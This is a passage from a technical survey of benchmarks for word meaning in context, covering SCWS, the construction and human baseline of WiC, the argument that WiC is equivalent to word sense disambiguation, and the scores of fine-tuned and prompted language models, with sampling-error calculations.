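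The low agreement between raters is also a weakness, though it may come from how Huang and colleagues collected the ratings. *BCWS* reports a correlation of 0.83 between one rater and the rest for English and Chinese words in sentences, so people can agree on this kind of task. Its eleven raters all had good English test scores, and each rated every pair. They were encouraged to use a dictionary, and some questions were repeated to check their consistency. The comparison is loose because the word pairs differ from those in SCWS, but the gap in agreement is very large.

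Armendariz and colleagues suspect that some SCWS raters did not read the sentences. The target words were in bold, and raters could complete the task without reading the rest. They also found that raters often gave the same pair very different scores. Skipping the sentences would matter more than ordinary carelessness, because averaging does not remove an error that many raters share. If most raters judged the words alone, the mean of ten ratings would reliably measure how similar the words are without context, and static embeddings would score well for that reason. The estimate of 0.92 concerns only how well a model could predict the average rating, not whether that rating reflects the context.

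At least some SCWS raters read the sentences around the words. In WordSim-353, which has no sentences, "bank" and "money" have a similarity of 8.5 out of 10, according to Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*. In SCWS, where "bank" means a riverbank, the average is 2.5. Raters who considered only the words would hardly have scored the pair so low, though one pair is not much evidence about all 2,003 in the dataset.

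Noise also makes small differences between models harder to interpret. Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *A critique of word similarity as a method for evaluating distributional semantic models*, argue that low agreement between annotators and small datasets make it hard to find significant differences. SCWS is larger than most similarity datasets, but a correlation near 0.65 on its 2,003 pairs still has a standard error of about 0.013. Two models tested on the same pairs share part of that error, so a suitable significance test could detect a smaller gap. Faruqui and colleagues found that papers on word similarity consistently left out such tests.

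### Correct senses lower the score

None of this shows whether multi-prototype models improved on SCWS because they separated senses, which Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018) tested directly in *Coming to Your Senses*. They argued that a dataset can measure how well a model represents senses only if a model with correct senses outscores one with a single vector per word.

They took the correct senses from OntoNotes, 1.5 million words of English text in which people had labelled the senses of 8,675 different words. They dropped sentences that contained unlabelled ambiguous words, which removed about 40% of the text.

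OntoNotes is tiny for training word vectors, which usually takes hundreds of millions of words. Dubossarsky and colleagues therefore also created artificial ambiguity in Wikipedia. For example, they might replace every "ring" and every "table" with one shared form, called a pseudo-word, and record which word had stood where. The pseudo-word then has two senses, and the correct label for every occurrence is known. They merged random pairs of common words in one version, and pairs designed to resemble the related senses of real polysemous words in the other. They merged the words in the test pairs in the same way.

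They then trained skip-gram vectors of 300 numbers twice on each text, once with a separate vector for each sense and once ignoring the labels. To compare words with several sense vectors, they averaged over the senses. The scores on SCWS, multiplied by 100, were:

| Training text | Before merging | One vector per word | Average over correct senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | – | 64.0 | 62.6 |
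| Wikipedia, random words merged | 66 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| Wikipedia, related words merged | 66 | 65.9 | 65.7 |

Correct senses lowered the score in all three cases, and the same happened on WordSim-353. The drop was 9.1 points for random mergers but only 0.2 for the mergers that most resemble ordinary polysemy.

Forcing two words to share a vector lowered the score by 1.7 points when the words were chosen at random, and by about 0.1 when they were related. Even a model that resolved the ambiguity perfectly could gain back only that much. Huang and colleagues had reported a gain of 4.2 points from using several vectors per word and averaging over them. That gain is hard to attribute to better handling of senses if ambiguity lowers the score so little.

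### Random senses raise it

Dubossarsky and colleagues suspected that the earlier gains came from splitting up a word's occurrences, whether or not the split followed its meanings. To check, they assigned each occurrence of a word to a "sense" at random and trained a vector for each group. Each group for "bank" would mix river and loan uses in about the same proportions as the full text. Changing the number of groups or making one much larger than the others made little difference to the results.

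The random senses raised the SCWS score from 65.7 to 67.3. MSSG, the model by Neelakantan and colleagues, had improved by almost the same amount, from 65.5 to 67.2, with senses learned from context.

They then retrained Li and Jurafsky's model and SW2V, another published model that learns word and sense vectors together from sense-tagged text. For each, they compared the model's own sense assignments with a shuffled version that kept the number of occurrences per sense but removed their link to meaning.

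| Model | Sense labels | One vector per word | Average over senses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Jurafsky's model | original | 58.9 | 66.2 | 7.3 |
| Li and Jurafsky's model | shuffled | 57.4 | 66.2 | 8.8 |
| SW2V | original | 57.2 | 62.1 | 4.9 |
| SW2V | shuffled | 62.4 | 65.2 | 2.8 |

Li and Jurafsky's model got exactly the same final score with real and shuffled senses. For SW2V, shuffling gave a higher final score but a smaller gain over the single-vector version, which had also improved. Random senses did not help on every dataset. On WordSim-353, plain skip-gram scored 69.8 with them and 70 with one vector per word. Still, a gain on SCWS that remains after shuffling can't be evidence that a model has found real senses.

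Dubossarsky and colleagues found further support for this conclusion when they measured how far apart each word's sense vectors were in four sets of vectors. The sense vectors from the two published models, which had gained on the similarity tests, were closer together than those for the pseudo-words, which had not gained. Vectors trained on random portions of the same word's uses should be close together, because they all describe the same mixture of meanings.

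### Why splitting a word at random might help

Dubossarsky and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let Xᵢ be the vector for word i in a randomly chosen sample of text, scaled to length 1, and let Xⱼ be the same for word j. They take the similarity of the words to be the expected product of these vectors, E[XᵢXⱼ]. This splits into two parts:

E[XᵢXⱼ] = E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ] + cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The covariance is positive when the two vectors tend to shift in the same direction from one sample to the next. In an invented example, "coffee" and "tea" both have the vector (1, 0) in recipes and (0, 1) in trade news. Their dot product is 1 in each kind of text, so the average dot product is also 1. But each word's average vector is (0.5, 0.5), and the dot product of those two averages is 0.5, so the covariance is the remaining 0.5.

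On this account, a single vector per word estimates only the average, so multiplying two such vectors leaves out the covariance. Training several vectors per word on different parts of the text and comparing the vectors from matching parts would recover it. With more vectors, each has less training text, so Dubossarsky and colleagues expect an improvement only for a small number of senses.

The covariance argument doesn't explain why random splitting would help with AvgSim or AvgSimC, though the experiments show that it can help. AvgSim, the plain average over senses, compares every vector of one word with every vector of the other and doesn't match them up. For "coffee" and "tea" it gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which still leaves out the covariance. The covariance is always missing, because the average product over all combinations equals the product of the two averages. AvgSimC weights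 the senses separately for each word, but this only changes which averages are multiplied. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging cancels some of the accidental error in each vector.

### What the controls leave open

The main comparisons in *Coming to Your Senses* average over a word's senses and ignore the test sentences. AvgSim does the same, so these comparisons are a good check on its gains. The averaging also makes it less surprising that scores drop even when the senses are correct. If "table" and "ring" are merged into one form, averaging compares "chair" partly with "ring", even when the pair is about a table. Choosing the right sense would restore the separate vector for "table" and roughly the score from before the merger.

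Dubossarsky and colleagues used averaging because it had usually scored best in earlier work, while choosing one sense had scored far lower. They took this gap as a further sign that the benefit did not come from identifying senses. They also say that their results are no evidence for or against the accuracy of the sense vectors themselves. They conclude more broadly that word similarity tasks are unsuitable for testing sense representations. Their experiments do not establish this for SCWS, because they never use the sentences that distinguish it from WordSim-353.

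The gains that do depend on the context sentences have therefore not been tested against a control. Huang and colleagues added 2.9 points by weighting senses according to context, and MUSE beat skip-gram by 2.7 points while choosing a single sense for each word. A suitable control would be to shuffle the sense labels before the model chooses one. If a model still beat skip-gram with shuffled labels, its advantage could not come from picking the right meaning.

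## How the Word-in-Context dataset was built and checked

Static embeddings do well on SCWS because most of its pairs contain two different words. WiC removes this advantage by using the same word in both halves of every pair. Each item shows a noun or verb in two short contexts, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both.

In one example from Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, the first context for "bed" is about trash on the bed of a river and the second is about a glass of water beside a bed at night, so the correct answer is "different". Their other examples include "justify", where the answer is also "different" for "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means". The answer for "window" is "same", because it means a stretch of time in both contexts, one about catching thieves and the other about finishing work on a lawn.

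When a word has the same form in both sentences, a static embedding gives it the same vector in each. The cosine is then always 1, so a threshold classifier has to give all of these pairs the same answer. Half of them are labeled "same", so it gets 50%. Most static embeddings have separate vectors for inflected forms such as "justify" and "justifies", but the difference between those vectors doesn't depend on the surrounding sentences.

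### From dictionary examples to labelled pairs

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados built WiC from the example phrases and sentences that dictionaries use to illustrate word senses. They took 23,949 examples from WordNet, 10,564 from Wiktionary (a dictionary that volunteers write online), and 636 from VerbNet (a database of English verbs). They connected the three using existing links in BabelNet, a large multilingual network of word senses. These links match Wiktionary and VerbNet entries to WordNet senses.

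A pair of examples is labelled "same" if a resource lists both under the same sense of the word, and "different" if it lists them under different senses. Nobody judged the pairs one by one. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados considered these labels reliable because lexicographers choose examples that set one sense apart from another. The examples can be very short, though, and one context is just "air pollution".

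Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados first set aside 1,600 pairs for testing and 800 for development, which researchers use to tune settings such as a cosine cut-off. In these two parts, no target word could have more than three pairs and no sentence could appear twice, so that a few words with many examples would not dominate. Pairs that shared no sentence with either part became the training set. They then used a partly automatic check to find wrong part-of-speech tags, badly formed examples and faulty links between the resources, repaired what they could and removed the rest.

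They also wanted to keep out distinctions that hardly anyone would notice. WordNet lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", with separate ones for moving fast, travelling rapidly and running with the ball. They therefore removed a pair if WordNet links its two senses directly, lists them as "sisters" under the same more general term, or puts them in the same supersense, one of 44 broad categories such as shape, substance or event.

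| Part | Pairs | Different target words | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,428 | 1,256 | 49% | 51% |
| Development | 638 | 599 | 62% | 38% |
| Test | 1,400 | 1,184 | 59% | 41% |

Only 36% of the target words in the test set also occur in the training set, which makes it hard for a system to succeed by learning facts about particular words.

The pruning can only have removed "different" pairs, because the two uses in a "same" pair share a sense and therefore a supersense, one of 44 broad categories. If the rules worked as described, the two uses of a word have different supersenses in every remaining "different" pair and the same supersense in every "same" pair. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados don't discuss the consequence, which is that a model that could tell only the word's supersense in each sentence would get every pair right.

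Supersenses are also only a rough guide to how far apart two meanings are. WordNet classes both a pen for writing and a pen for sheep as man-made objects, so the rule removes this pair, although speakers would not confuse the two. But it separates "bank" the institution, which is a group, from "bank" the building, which is an object. Haber and Poesio's raters judged related senses like these to be much closer to "same" than to "different".

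### What the human score of 80% measures

To see how hard the dataset was for people, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had four annotators label 100 test pairs each. The annotators were not lexicographers, had no dictionary and did not know how many senses WordNet lists for a word. They scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, an average of 80%. Two of them labeled 50 of the same pairs and agreed on 80% of them.

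Two annotators averaged only 57% accuracy on a sample of 100 pairs that pruning had removed. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took this as evidence that pruning had made the dataset clearer. If the removed pairs were all labelled "different", as the pruning rules imply, the annotators called an average of 43% of them "same".

The 80% figure measures how often ordinary readers, working without a dictionary, match lexicographers' decisions about word senses. A reader can miss a label through carelessness, or can understand both sentences but divide the word's senses differently than the lexicographers did.

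The agreement figure suggests that some of the apparent errors were cases where the annotators agreed with each other and not with the dictionary. If two annotators each departed from the labels on 20% of pairs, independently of each other, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The measured agreement was 80%. Assuming each annotator also scored 80% on the shared pairs, this implies that both departed from the label on the same 10% of pairs, compared with the 4% expected by chance. That is only five pairs out of 50, so the evidence is thin.

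The instructions may have added to the mismatch. To make the task easier to understand, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados asked annotators whether the two words would belong to the same dictionary entry. But an entry usually lists several senses, so anyone who took the question literally would answer "same" for many related senses that WiC counts as different.

A small experiment at a conference in Copenhagen shows how far readers and labels can diverge. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, report the votes of 25 participants on six WiC pairs:

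| Target word | WiC label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | different | 18 | 7 |
| take | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority disagreed with the label on three of the six pairs. Most participants thought "picture" had the same meaning in a "depressing picture of life in Poland" and in "no clear picture of himself", and most thought falling asleep and falling to pieces were different kinds of falling. The six pairs are not a random sample, since Declerck and colleagues list these three among WiC items they consider ambiguous or mislabelled. But the votes show that asking more people would not always bring the human answer closer to the label.

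Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados call the 80% an estimate of the upper bound of human performance, and add that annotators with access to sense definitions would have done substantially better. The figure limits systems even less, because they can learn the lexicographers' habits from the training pairs or draw on the dictionary itself. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, searched WordNet for the sentences in the test set. For about half the pairs, they could find the sense of the word in both examples and tell whether the two senses matched. By guessing randomly on the rest, they got 76.1% of the test set right, less than four points below the human average, without analyzing what the sentences mean.

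The human average also has a standard error of about two points, since it comes from 350 different pairs.

### The first results

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados then tested frozen vectors from several kinds of model. The contextual models were BERT and two earlier ones, ELMo and Context2vec, which use LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. From each of three multi-prototype models, they took the sense vector closest to the average vector of the words in the context. As a check, they included a bag-of-words baseline, which averages the word2vec vectors of all the words in each context and compares the two averages, without any information about which word is the target.

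For each set of vectors they tried a threshold classifier, with the cut-off tuned on the development pairs in steps of 0.02, and a small network with 100 hidden units. The network's scores are averages over five runs. A second baseline, a small LSTM trained directly on the sentences, has no threshold score. In the published paper, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Threshold | Small network |
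|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| BERT Base | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| DeConf (multi-prototype) | 62.1 | 52.4 |
| Bag of words | 61.0 | 54.2 |
| Context2vec | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| SW2V (multi-prototype) | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| ELMo, first layer | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| ELMo, three layers combined | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| JBT (multi-prototype) | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Sentence LSTM | – | 53.1 |

The best result is about 14 points above guessing and 16 points below the human average. The bag of words beat ELMo and Context2vec and came within 2.8 points of BERT Large. Presumably two sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to share a topic, so comparing whole sentences gets some pairs right without representing the target word's meaning. Accuracy of around 60% on WiC is therefore weak evidence that a model's word vectors distinguish senses.

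DeConf, the model from *De-Conflated Semantic Representations*, did best after BERT. It has an advantage over most of the others because it builds its sense vectors from WordNet, the main source of WiC's labels.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados later revised the threshold scores. BERT Large rose to 65.5 and the bag of words fell to 58.7, widening the gap to 6.8 points. The bag of words still beat ELMo, now at 57.7, but no longer beat Context2vec, at 59.3. With 1,400 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the bag of words, ELMo and Context2vec is uncertain. BERT's lead over the bag of words is fairly clear in the revised scores but much less so in the published ones. They also note that Context2vec leaves the target word's own vector out of its representation. It still did at least as well as ELMo, which represents the target word as well as its context.

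### The argument that WiC is word sense disambiguation

WiC questions don't include a list of senses, unlike word sense disambiguation (WSD), an older task in which a system is given a word in a sentence and has to pick the right sense from a dictionary's list. Researchers disagreed about whether WiC was a new task or WSD in another form. Hauer and Kondrak argue that the two are equivalent, meaning that a perfect method for either one could be used to solve the other.

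Their argument assumes that two uses of a word share a meaning exactly when they share a sense. They call this the sense-meaning hypothesis. They use "sense" to mean a sense in an ideal wordnet, in which every concept has exactly one synset, and they regard the actual WordNet as an imperfect version of this ideal.

Given the hypothesis, solving WiC with WSD is simple. Find the sense of the target word w in each context, C₁ and C₂, and check whether they match:

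WiC(C₁, C₂, w) is true ⇔ WSD(C₁, w) = WSD(C₂, w)

The other direction goes through a third task, target sense verification (TSV), which asks whether a word has one given sense in a sentence. A method for TSV can solve WSD by trying each sense in the list until one fits. A method for WiC can in turn solve TSV, if an example sentence takes the place of the sense. Together these steps give

WSD(C, w) = s ⇔ WiC(C, Cₛ, w) is true

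where Cₛ is a context that uses w unambiguously in sense s. Take "They dragged the canoe up the bank", and suppose that "bank" has two senses. A WiC system compares the sentence with "The bank approved her loan" and answers "different". It then compares it with "Grass grew along the bank of the stream" and answers "same", so the sense is the one that the second example illustrates.

*Solving Word-Sense Disambiguation and Word-Sense Induction with Dictionary Examples* (2025) applies this procedure by using a WiC classifier to compare a sentence with example sentences for each known sense. If no example matches reliably, the word may have a sense that the dictionary lacks. The method still needs a dictionary or another source of examples to name a sense.

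### Testing the equivalence

WiC cannot test the hypothesis that two uses of a word have the same meaning exactly when they have the same sense. Its labels are based on whether the two uses share a WordNet sense, so no pair could be a counterexample. Hauer and Kondrak instead used the English part of MCL-WiC, a later dataset whose makers selected and labelled the sentence pairs by hand with the help of several dictionaries.

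In one experiment, Hauer and Kondrak used a WiC system that was 88.0% accurate on MCL-WiC to do word sense disambiguation (WSD). Instead of real example sentences, they gave it template sentences stating that the word "in this context means" a given definition. The system found the right sense for 47.9% of 455 words in sentences from a standard WSD test. The words had 8.5 senses on average, so Hauer and Kondrak calculated that the system would answer all the comparisons for a word correctly only 0.88^8.5 ≈ 34% of the time. They took the higher result as support for the equivalence of WiC and WSD.

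But 34% is too low a standard. The procedure chooses the sense with the highest score, so it can succeed even when the system also wrongly answers "same" for other senses. In theory, the system should answer "same" for exactly one sense per word, but it did so in only 48 of the 455 cases. It picked the right sense in 38 of those 48, about as well as a leading WSD system did on the same cases.

Hauer and Kondrak's experiment in the opposite direction is more informative. They ran that WSD system on both sentences of each MCL-WiC pair and labeled the pair "same" if the system chose the same sense for both. They used the system's 80.1% score on standard WSD tests to predict how accurate this would be if the hypothesis held. Let p = 0.801 be the probability of a correct sense and k = 4.73 the average number of senses. If all wrong senses are equally likely, each has probability q = (1 − p)/(k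 − 1) ≈ 0.053.

The method gets a "same" pair right if it finds the correct sense twice or makes the same mistake twice:

p² + (k − 1)q² ≈ 0.653

It gets a "different" pair wrong if one mistake happens to produce the other sentence's sense, or if both mistakes coincide:

2pq + (k − 2)q² ≈ 0.093

With equal numbers of both kinds, the expected accuracy is (0.653 + 0.907)/2 ≈ 78%. The measured accuracy was 78.5% on 975 pairs.

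The match is close, but the prediction is sensitive to p. If the WSD system scored three points higher on these sentences than on the standard tests, the same 78.5% would be consistent with about 4% of pairs violating the hypothesis.

Hauer and Kondrak also looked for violations by hand. They examined 20 of the method's errors and assigned WordNet senses to another 60 randomly chosen pairs. Of the 60, 55 fitted the hypothesis. They attributed the other five to faulty word boundaries, senses missing from WordNet and a wrong label, and found similar explanations for the 20 errors. They concluded that there was no clear evidence against the equivalence.

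### What the evidence leaves open

Some of those explanations make the hypothesis hard to refute. MCL-WiC labels "campaign" as having the same meaning in a phrase about an election and in one about changing people's behaviour. Hauer and Kondrak call this an annotation error because the *Oxford English Dictionary* separates the two. When WordNet had no sense for a "spotter" in motor racing, Hauer and Kondrak counted that as a gap in WordNet. Both judgements may be right. But if a label that conflicts with a dictionary can be called an annotation error, and a distinction missing from a dictionary can be called a gap, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

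The annotators of MCL-WiC had also consulted dictionaries, including Oxford's, so their agreement with WordNet is evidence that dictionaries largely agree with each other. It is weaker evidence that readers without a dictionary divide meanings in the same way, and the human scores on WiC suggest that they often don't.

Hauer and Kondrak (2023) later extended the hypothesis to pairs of words in different languages in *Taxonomy of Problems in Lexical Semantics*, again using a WSD system to decide whether the meanings matched. The same kind of calculation predicted an accuracy of 75.2%, but the results ranged from 51.8% to 55.1%, not far above guessing. They examined 50 errors on English and French pairs and blamed 41 on the WSD system and most of the others on word boundaries, so they still counted the experiment as support. In the earlier paper, a match between prediction and result had been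 part of the evidence, but here a gap of 20 points did not change the conclusion.

The equivalence also requires each use of a word to have exactly one sense. Hauer and Kondrak support this by noting that 99.7% of the labelled words in SemCor, a collection of text labelled with WordNet senses, have a single sense label, although that may partly reflect what the annotators expected to do. They acknowledge puns as an exception. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord instead let annotators rate how well each dictionary sense applied to a use. In a summary of such experiments, *graded sense and usage annotation*, they write that how people used the senses weakens the case for clear-cut boundaries.

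Treating sameness of meaning as sameness of sense also requires that if use A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Judgements of separate pairs may not meet this requirement. In a chain of slightly different uses of "run", a reader could judge that each use means the same as the next but that the first and last differ, and no list of senses can reproduce that set of answers.

### What changes when the model sees the senses

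In *WiC is Not WSD*, WiC's creators (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) reply to the equivalence argument. They accept that the tasks may formally reduce to each other, but argue that they test different things in practice. A WSD system is given a list of senses that shows how finely to divide a word's meanings, while a model doing WiC has to guess. For example, two uses of "club", one for a social club and one for a decision-making body, have the same meaning if "club" means any organised group, but different meanings on a narrower reading.

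Zhou and colleagues tested this on six open models released between 2023 and early 2025, using two new sets of WiC-style pairs. One had broad sense distinctions for 20 words such as "bank" and "crane", and the other had WordNet's fine ones. They gave each model the pairs with and without a list of the word's senses, and asked it to explain its answer before giving it or to answer directly. Average accuracies in per cent were:

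| Sense distinctions | Explanation first? | Without sense list | With sense list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | no | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Broad | yes | 78.5 | 84.9 |
| Fine | no | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Fine | yes | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The list raised the average by four to six points in every setting. This fits their argument that part of the difficulty is not knowing which distinctions count. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the list also gives the model information about what the word can mean, so the gain may not come from the level of detail alone.

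Zhou and colleagues also argue that WiC is harder than WSD even with the same list of senses, since the models averaged 92.7% when they chose broad senses for single sentences and 84.9% when they compared two. Much of this difference arises because a WiC answer depends on two sense choices, either of which can be wrong. When the models chose a sense for each sentence separately and the choices were then compared automatically, the average was 89.1%. Most of the remaining 4.2-point gap comes from one small Mistral model, which scored 61.5% when it answered directly and 82.3% through separate choices. The other five averaged about 90% either way. For most of these models, WiC with a sense list was little harder than doing WSD twice, as expected from Hauer and Kondrak's argument.

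Training experiments also point to a close connection between WiC and word sense disambiguation (WSD). Mujko and Schlechtweg (2026), in *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models*, trained a sentence-embedding model on about 200,000 WSD pairs, each made up of a sentence and a definition. It scored 69.3% on WiC, slightly above the 68.1% of a version trained on WiC's own pairs. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the WiC-trained version scoring 47.5% on a WSD test, compared with 67.0% for the WSD-trained one and 26.2% for guessing. Mujko and Schlechtweg suggest that models learn more from definitions than from pairs of sentences, but the WSD training set was also nearly 40 times as large.

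Without a sense list, models tended to divide meanings too finely. When Zhou and colleagues asked for answers without explanations on the broad distinctions, the models correctly labelled 94.0% of the "different" pairs but only 55.8% of the "same" pairs. Zhou and colleagues then had people examine 140 answers counted as errors on the fine-grained pairs. These annotators judged the model right in 76 cases and found that it had got the word's meaning wrong in only 19. They had first labelled each pair on their own, but they read the model's explanation before judging its answer, which may have swayed them.

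## What the scores of fine-tuned and prompted models on WiC show

The first experiments on WiC compared frozen vectors, but most scores published since then come from fine-tuning, which trains a model further on WiC's own pairs, or prompting, which gives the model the question in words. Both methods test whether a model can do the task, not whether its vector for the target word separates the senses.

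### How fine-tuning and prompting work

WiC became widely known through SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English-language tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled. They wanted tasks that were too hard for the best systems of the time but that most college-educated English speakers could solve. For WiC, they used the human score of 80% from Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados.

Their baseline model was BERT Large. They joined the two sentences of a pair into one input, with a separator token in between, and passed it through BERT. They then took three vectors from the output: one for a special token at the start of the input, which serves as a summary of the whole pair, and one for the target word in each sentence. A logistic regression classifier turned these into a probability:

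P(same) = σ(**a**·**s** + **b**·**t₁** + **c**·**t₂** + k)

Here **s** is the sentence-pair vector, **t₁** and **t₂** are the target-word vectors, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on WiC pairs adjusts the weights **a**, **b**, **c** and k, as well as all of BERT's own weights.

The formula adds a contribution from **t₁** to one from **t₂**, with no term for how similar the two vectors are. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when "bank" means a financial institution and −1 when it means a riverside. The right answer is "same" for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and "different" for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate those cases. If BERT had read the sentences separately with frozen weights, this classifier would fail on "bank" even though the vectors marked the senses perfectly.

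When fine-tuned BERT succeeds on WiC, it has compared the word's two uses before the classifier reads its vectors. Attention runs across both sentences, and fine-tuning changes the network until those vectors contain the result of the comparison. A good score shows that BERT can learn the task from a few thousand examples, but gives little evidence of how well the vectors separated senses before fine-tuning.

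Another design keeps the sentences apart. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) used a bi-encoder, which passes each sentence through the model separately, with markers around the target word, and then compares the two resulting vectors by cosine. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which in its usual form is

L = y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

where d is the cosine distance between the vectors, y is 1 for a "same" pair and 0 for a "different" one, and m is a chosen margin. The loss pulls the vectors of "same" pairs together and pushes those of "different" pairs apart until they are at least m from each other. A tuned cut-off then gives the answer. This looks just like a threshold classifier on frozen vectors, but here the training has moved the vectors so that the cut-off will work.

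Prompting does not change the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues gave each model the target word and both sentences, and asked for "True" or "False" in a fixed format. The model answers at the end of the prompt, some distance after both occurrences of the target word, and many errors can arise between reading the word and answering. When people examined 120 of the models' errors on broad sense distinctions, they found that the model had misread the word in 54 cases and had understood both uses but drawn the wrong conclusion in 21. In another 39, they agreed with the model rather than the label. Only the 54 misreadings could reflect a fault in how the model represents the word.

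### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The best-known results on the original test set are these:

| System | Year | Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 2019 | fine-tuned | 69.5 |
| SenseBERT Large | 2019 | fine-tuned | 72.1 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 2019 | fine-tuned | 76.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2020 | prompted with 32 solved examples | 49.4 |
| People | 2018 | no training | 80.0 |

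Some lists report 69.6% accuracy on WiC for fine-tuned BERT Large. Fine-tuning added about four points to the 65.5% that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados got by applying a cosine threshold to the model's frozen vectors.

SenseBERT is a version of BERT that was also trained to predict a masked word's WordNet supersense, a broad category such as "substance" or "event". This is close to training for WiC itself, because WiC's pruning rules imply that a pair is labelled "different" exactly when the supersenses of the word's two uses differ. SenseBERT's lead of 2.6 points is small given how relevant this training is to the task.

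T5, a Google model that writes its answer as text, was also trained on the task, but GPT-3 was not. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model did no better than guessing, even though its developers tried several ways of phrasing the question. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, also scored near chance, according to Zhou and colleagues. GPT-3's score shows that these prompts failed to get an answer out of its hidden states, but it doesn't show that those states mixed up the senses.

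The most detailed results for newer models come from Zhou and colleagues' broad and fine-grained WiC-style sets. The scores below are from models prompted to state the word's meaning in each sentence before answering. None of the models had trained on these sets, so the pairs were not split into training and test data.

| Model | Broad, no sense list | Broad, with list | Fine, no sense list | Fine, with list |
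|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 89.3 | 96.1 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 85.9 | 95.3 | 71.1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 80.8 | 88.7 | 68.3 | 74.8 |
| Mixtral, 8×7B | 74.8 | 84.2 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 73.0 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 67.0 | 83.5 | 56.2 | 66.6 |

Llama 3 8B gained 16.5 points on the broad set when the prompt listed the possible senses. The network was the same and processed the sentences the same way both times, so the score without the list can't measure what its vectors contain. The small DeepSeek model provides similar evidence. DeepSeek made it by training an 8B Llama model on worked-out solutions to problems, and it beat Llama 3 8B by 13.8 points without a sense list. Better word vectors might explain some of that difference, but more practice at reasoning towards an answer seems a likelier explanation. No published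 results compare the two models' vectors on these pairs.

Scores also varied widely between words. Without a list, both 70B models got every pair right for "pitcher", which means either a baseball player or a jug. On "club", the better of the two scored 67.7%. This fits the earlier point that readers can reasonably disagree about whether a tennis club and a voting committee are the same kind of thing.

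All six models are well behind the strongest ones of 2026. The closest evidence for those newer models comes from word sense disambiguation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports accuracies of 95.6% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no significant difference between any two of them. GPT-5.5 might have had an advantage because it had helped to find errors in the benchmark's labels, but the other two models had not, and they scored within a point of it.

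Hauer and Kondrak's formula gives a rough idea of what this would mean for WiC. With p = 0.956 and the 4.73 senses per word they used, choosing the word's sense in each sentence and comparing the two choices should give the right answer about 95% of the time. This estimate generously assumes that mistakes are independent and that the labels follow the same list of senses that the model is given.

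Accuracy on the original WiC would probably be lower, because most readers reject some of its labels. A score above roughly 80% means that a model's answers match lexicographers' judgments more often than ordinary readers' answers do.

Researchers still fine-tune smaller models on WiC. In 2026, Mujko and Schlechtweg found that training such a model on several WiC-style datasets together made its accuracy higher and more stable.

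### How much sampling error there is

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of pairs would have given a somewhat different score. If a system's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent pairs has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and in 95% of samples the score falls within about two standard errors of p. For an accuracy of 80% on WiC's 1,400 test pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,400) ≈ 1.1 points, so the margin is about ±2 points. The human estimate comes from only 400 judgements, which makes its margin about ±4 points, or slightly more because two annotators shared 50 of the pairs.

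T5's score is 3.1 points lower than the human average, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±4.5 points, so we can't tell from these scores whether T5 was less accurate than people or equally accurate. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, with a margin of error of ±2.6 points, which is consistent with guessing.

Comparing two systems on the same 1,400 pairs requires a different calculation, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Suppose that only one of BERT Large and SenseBERT is right on 280 of the pairs. The standard error of the gap is then about √280/1,400, or 1.2 points, and SenseBERT's lead of 2.6 points is just outside the margin of error. If the number of such pairs is 420, the lead is inside the margin. This number can't be worked out from the published accuracies alone.

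The broad set of Zhou and colleagues has 2,798 pairs covering 20 words. They averaged the accuracies of the 20 words, so "digit", with 10 pairs, counts as much as "java", with 824. For a model at 86%, this gives a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, compared with ±1.3 for a plain average over all pairs.

### Dictionary pages and released labels

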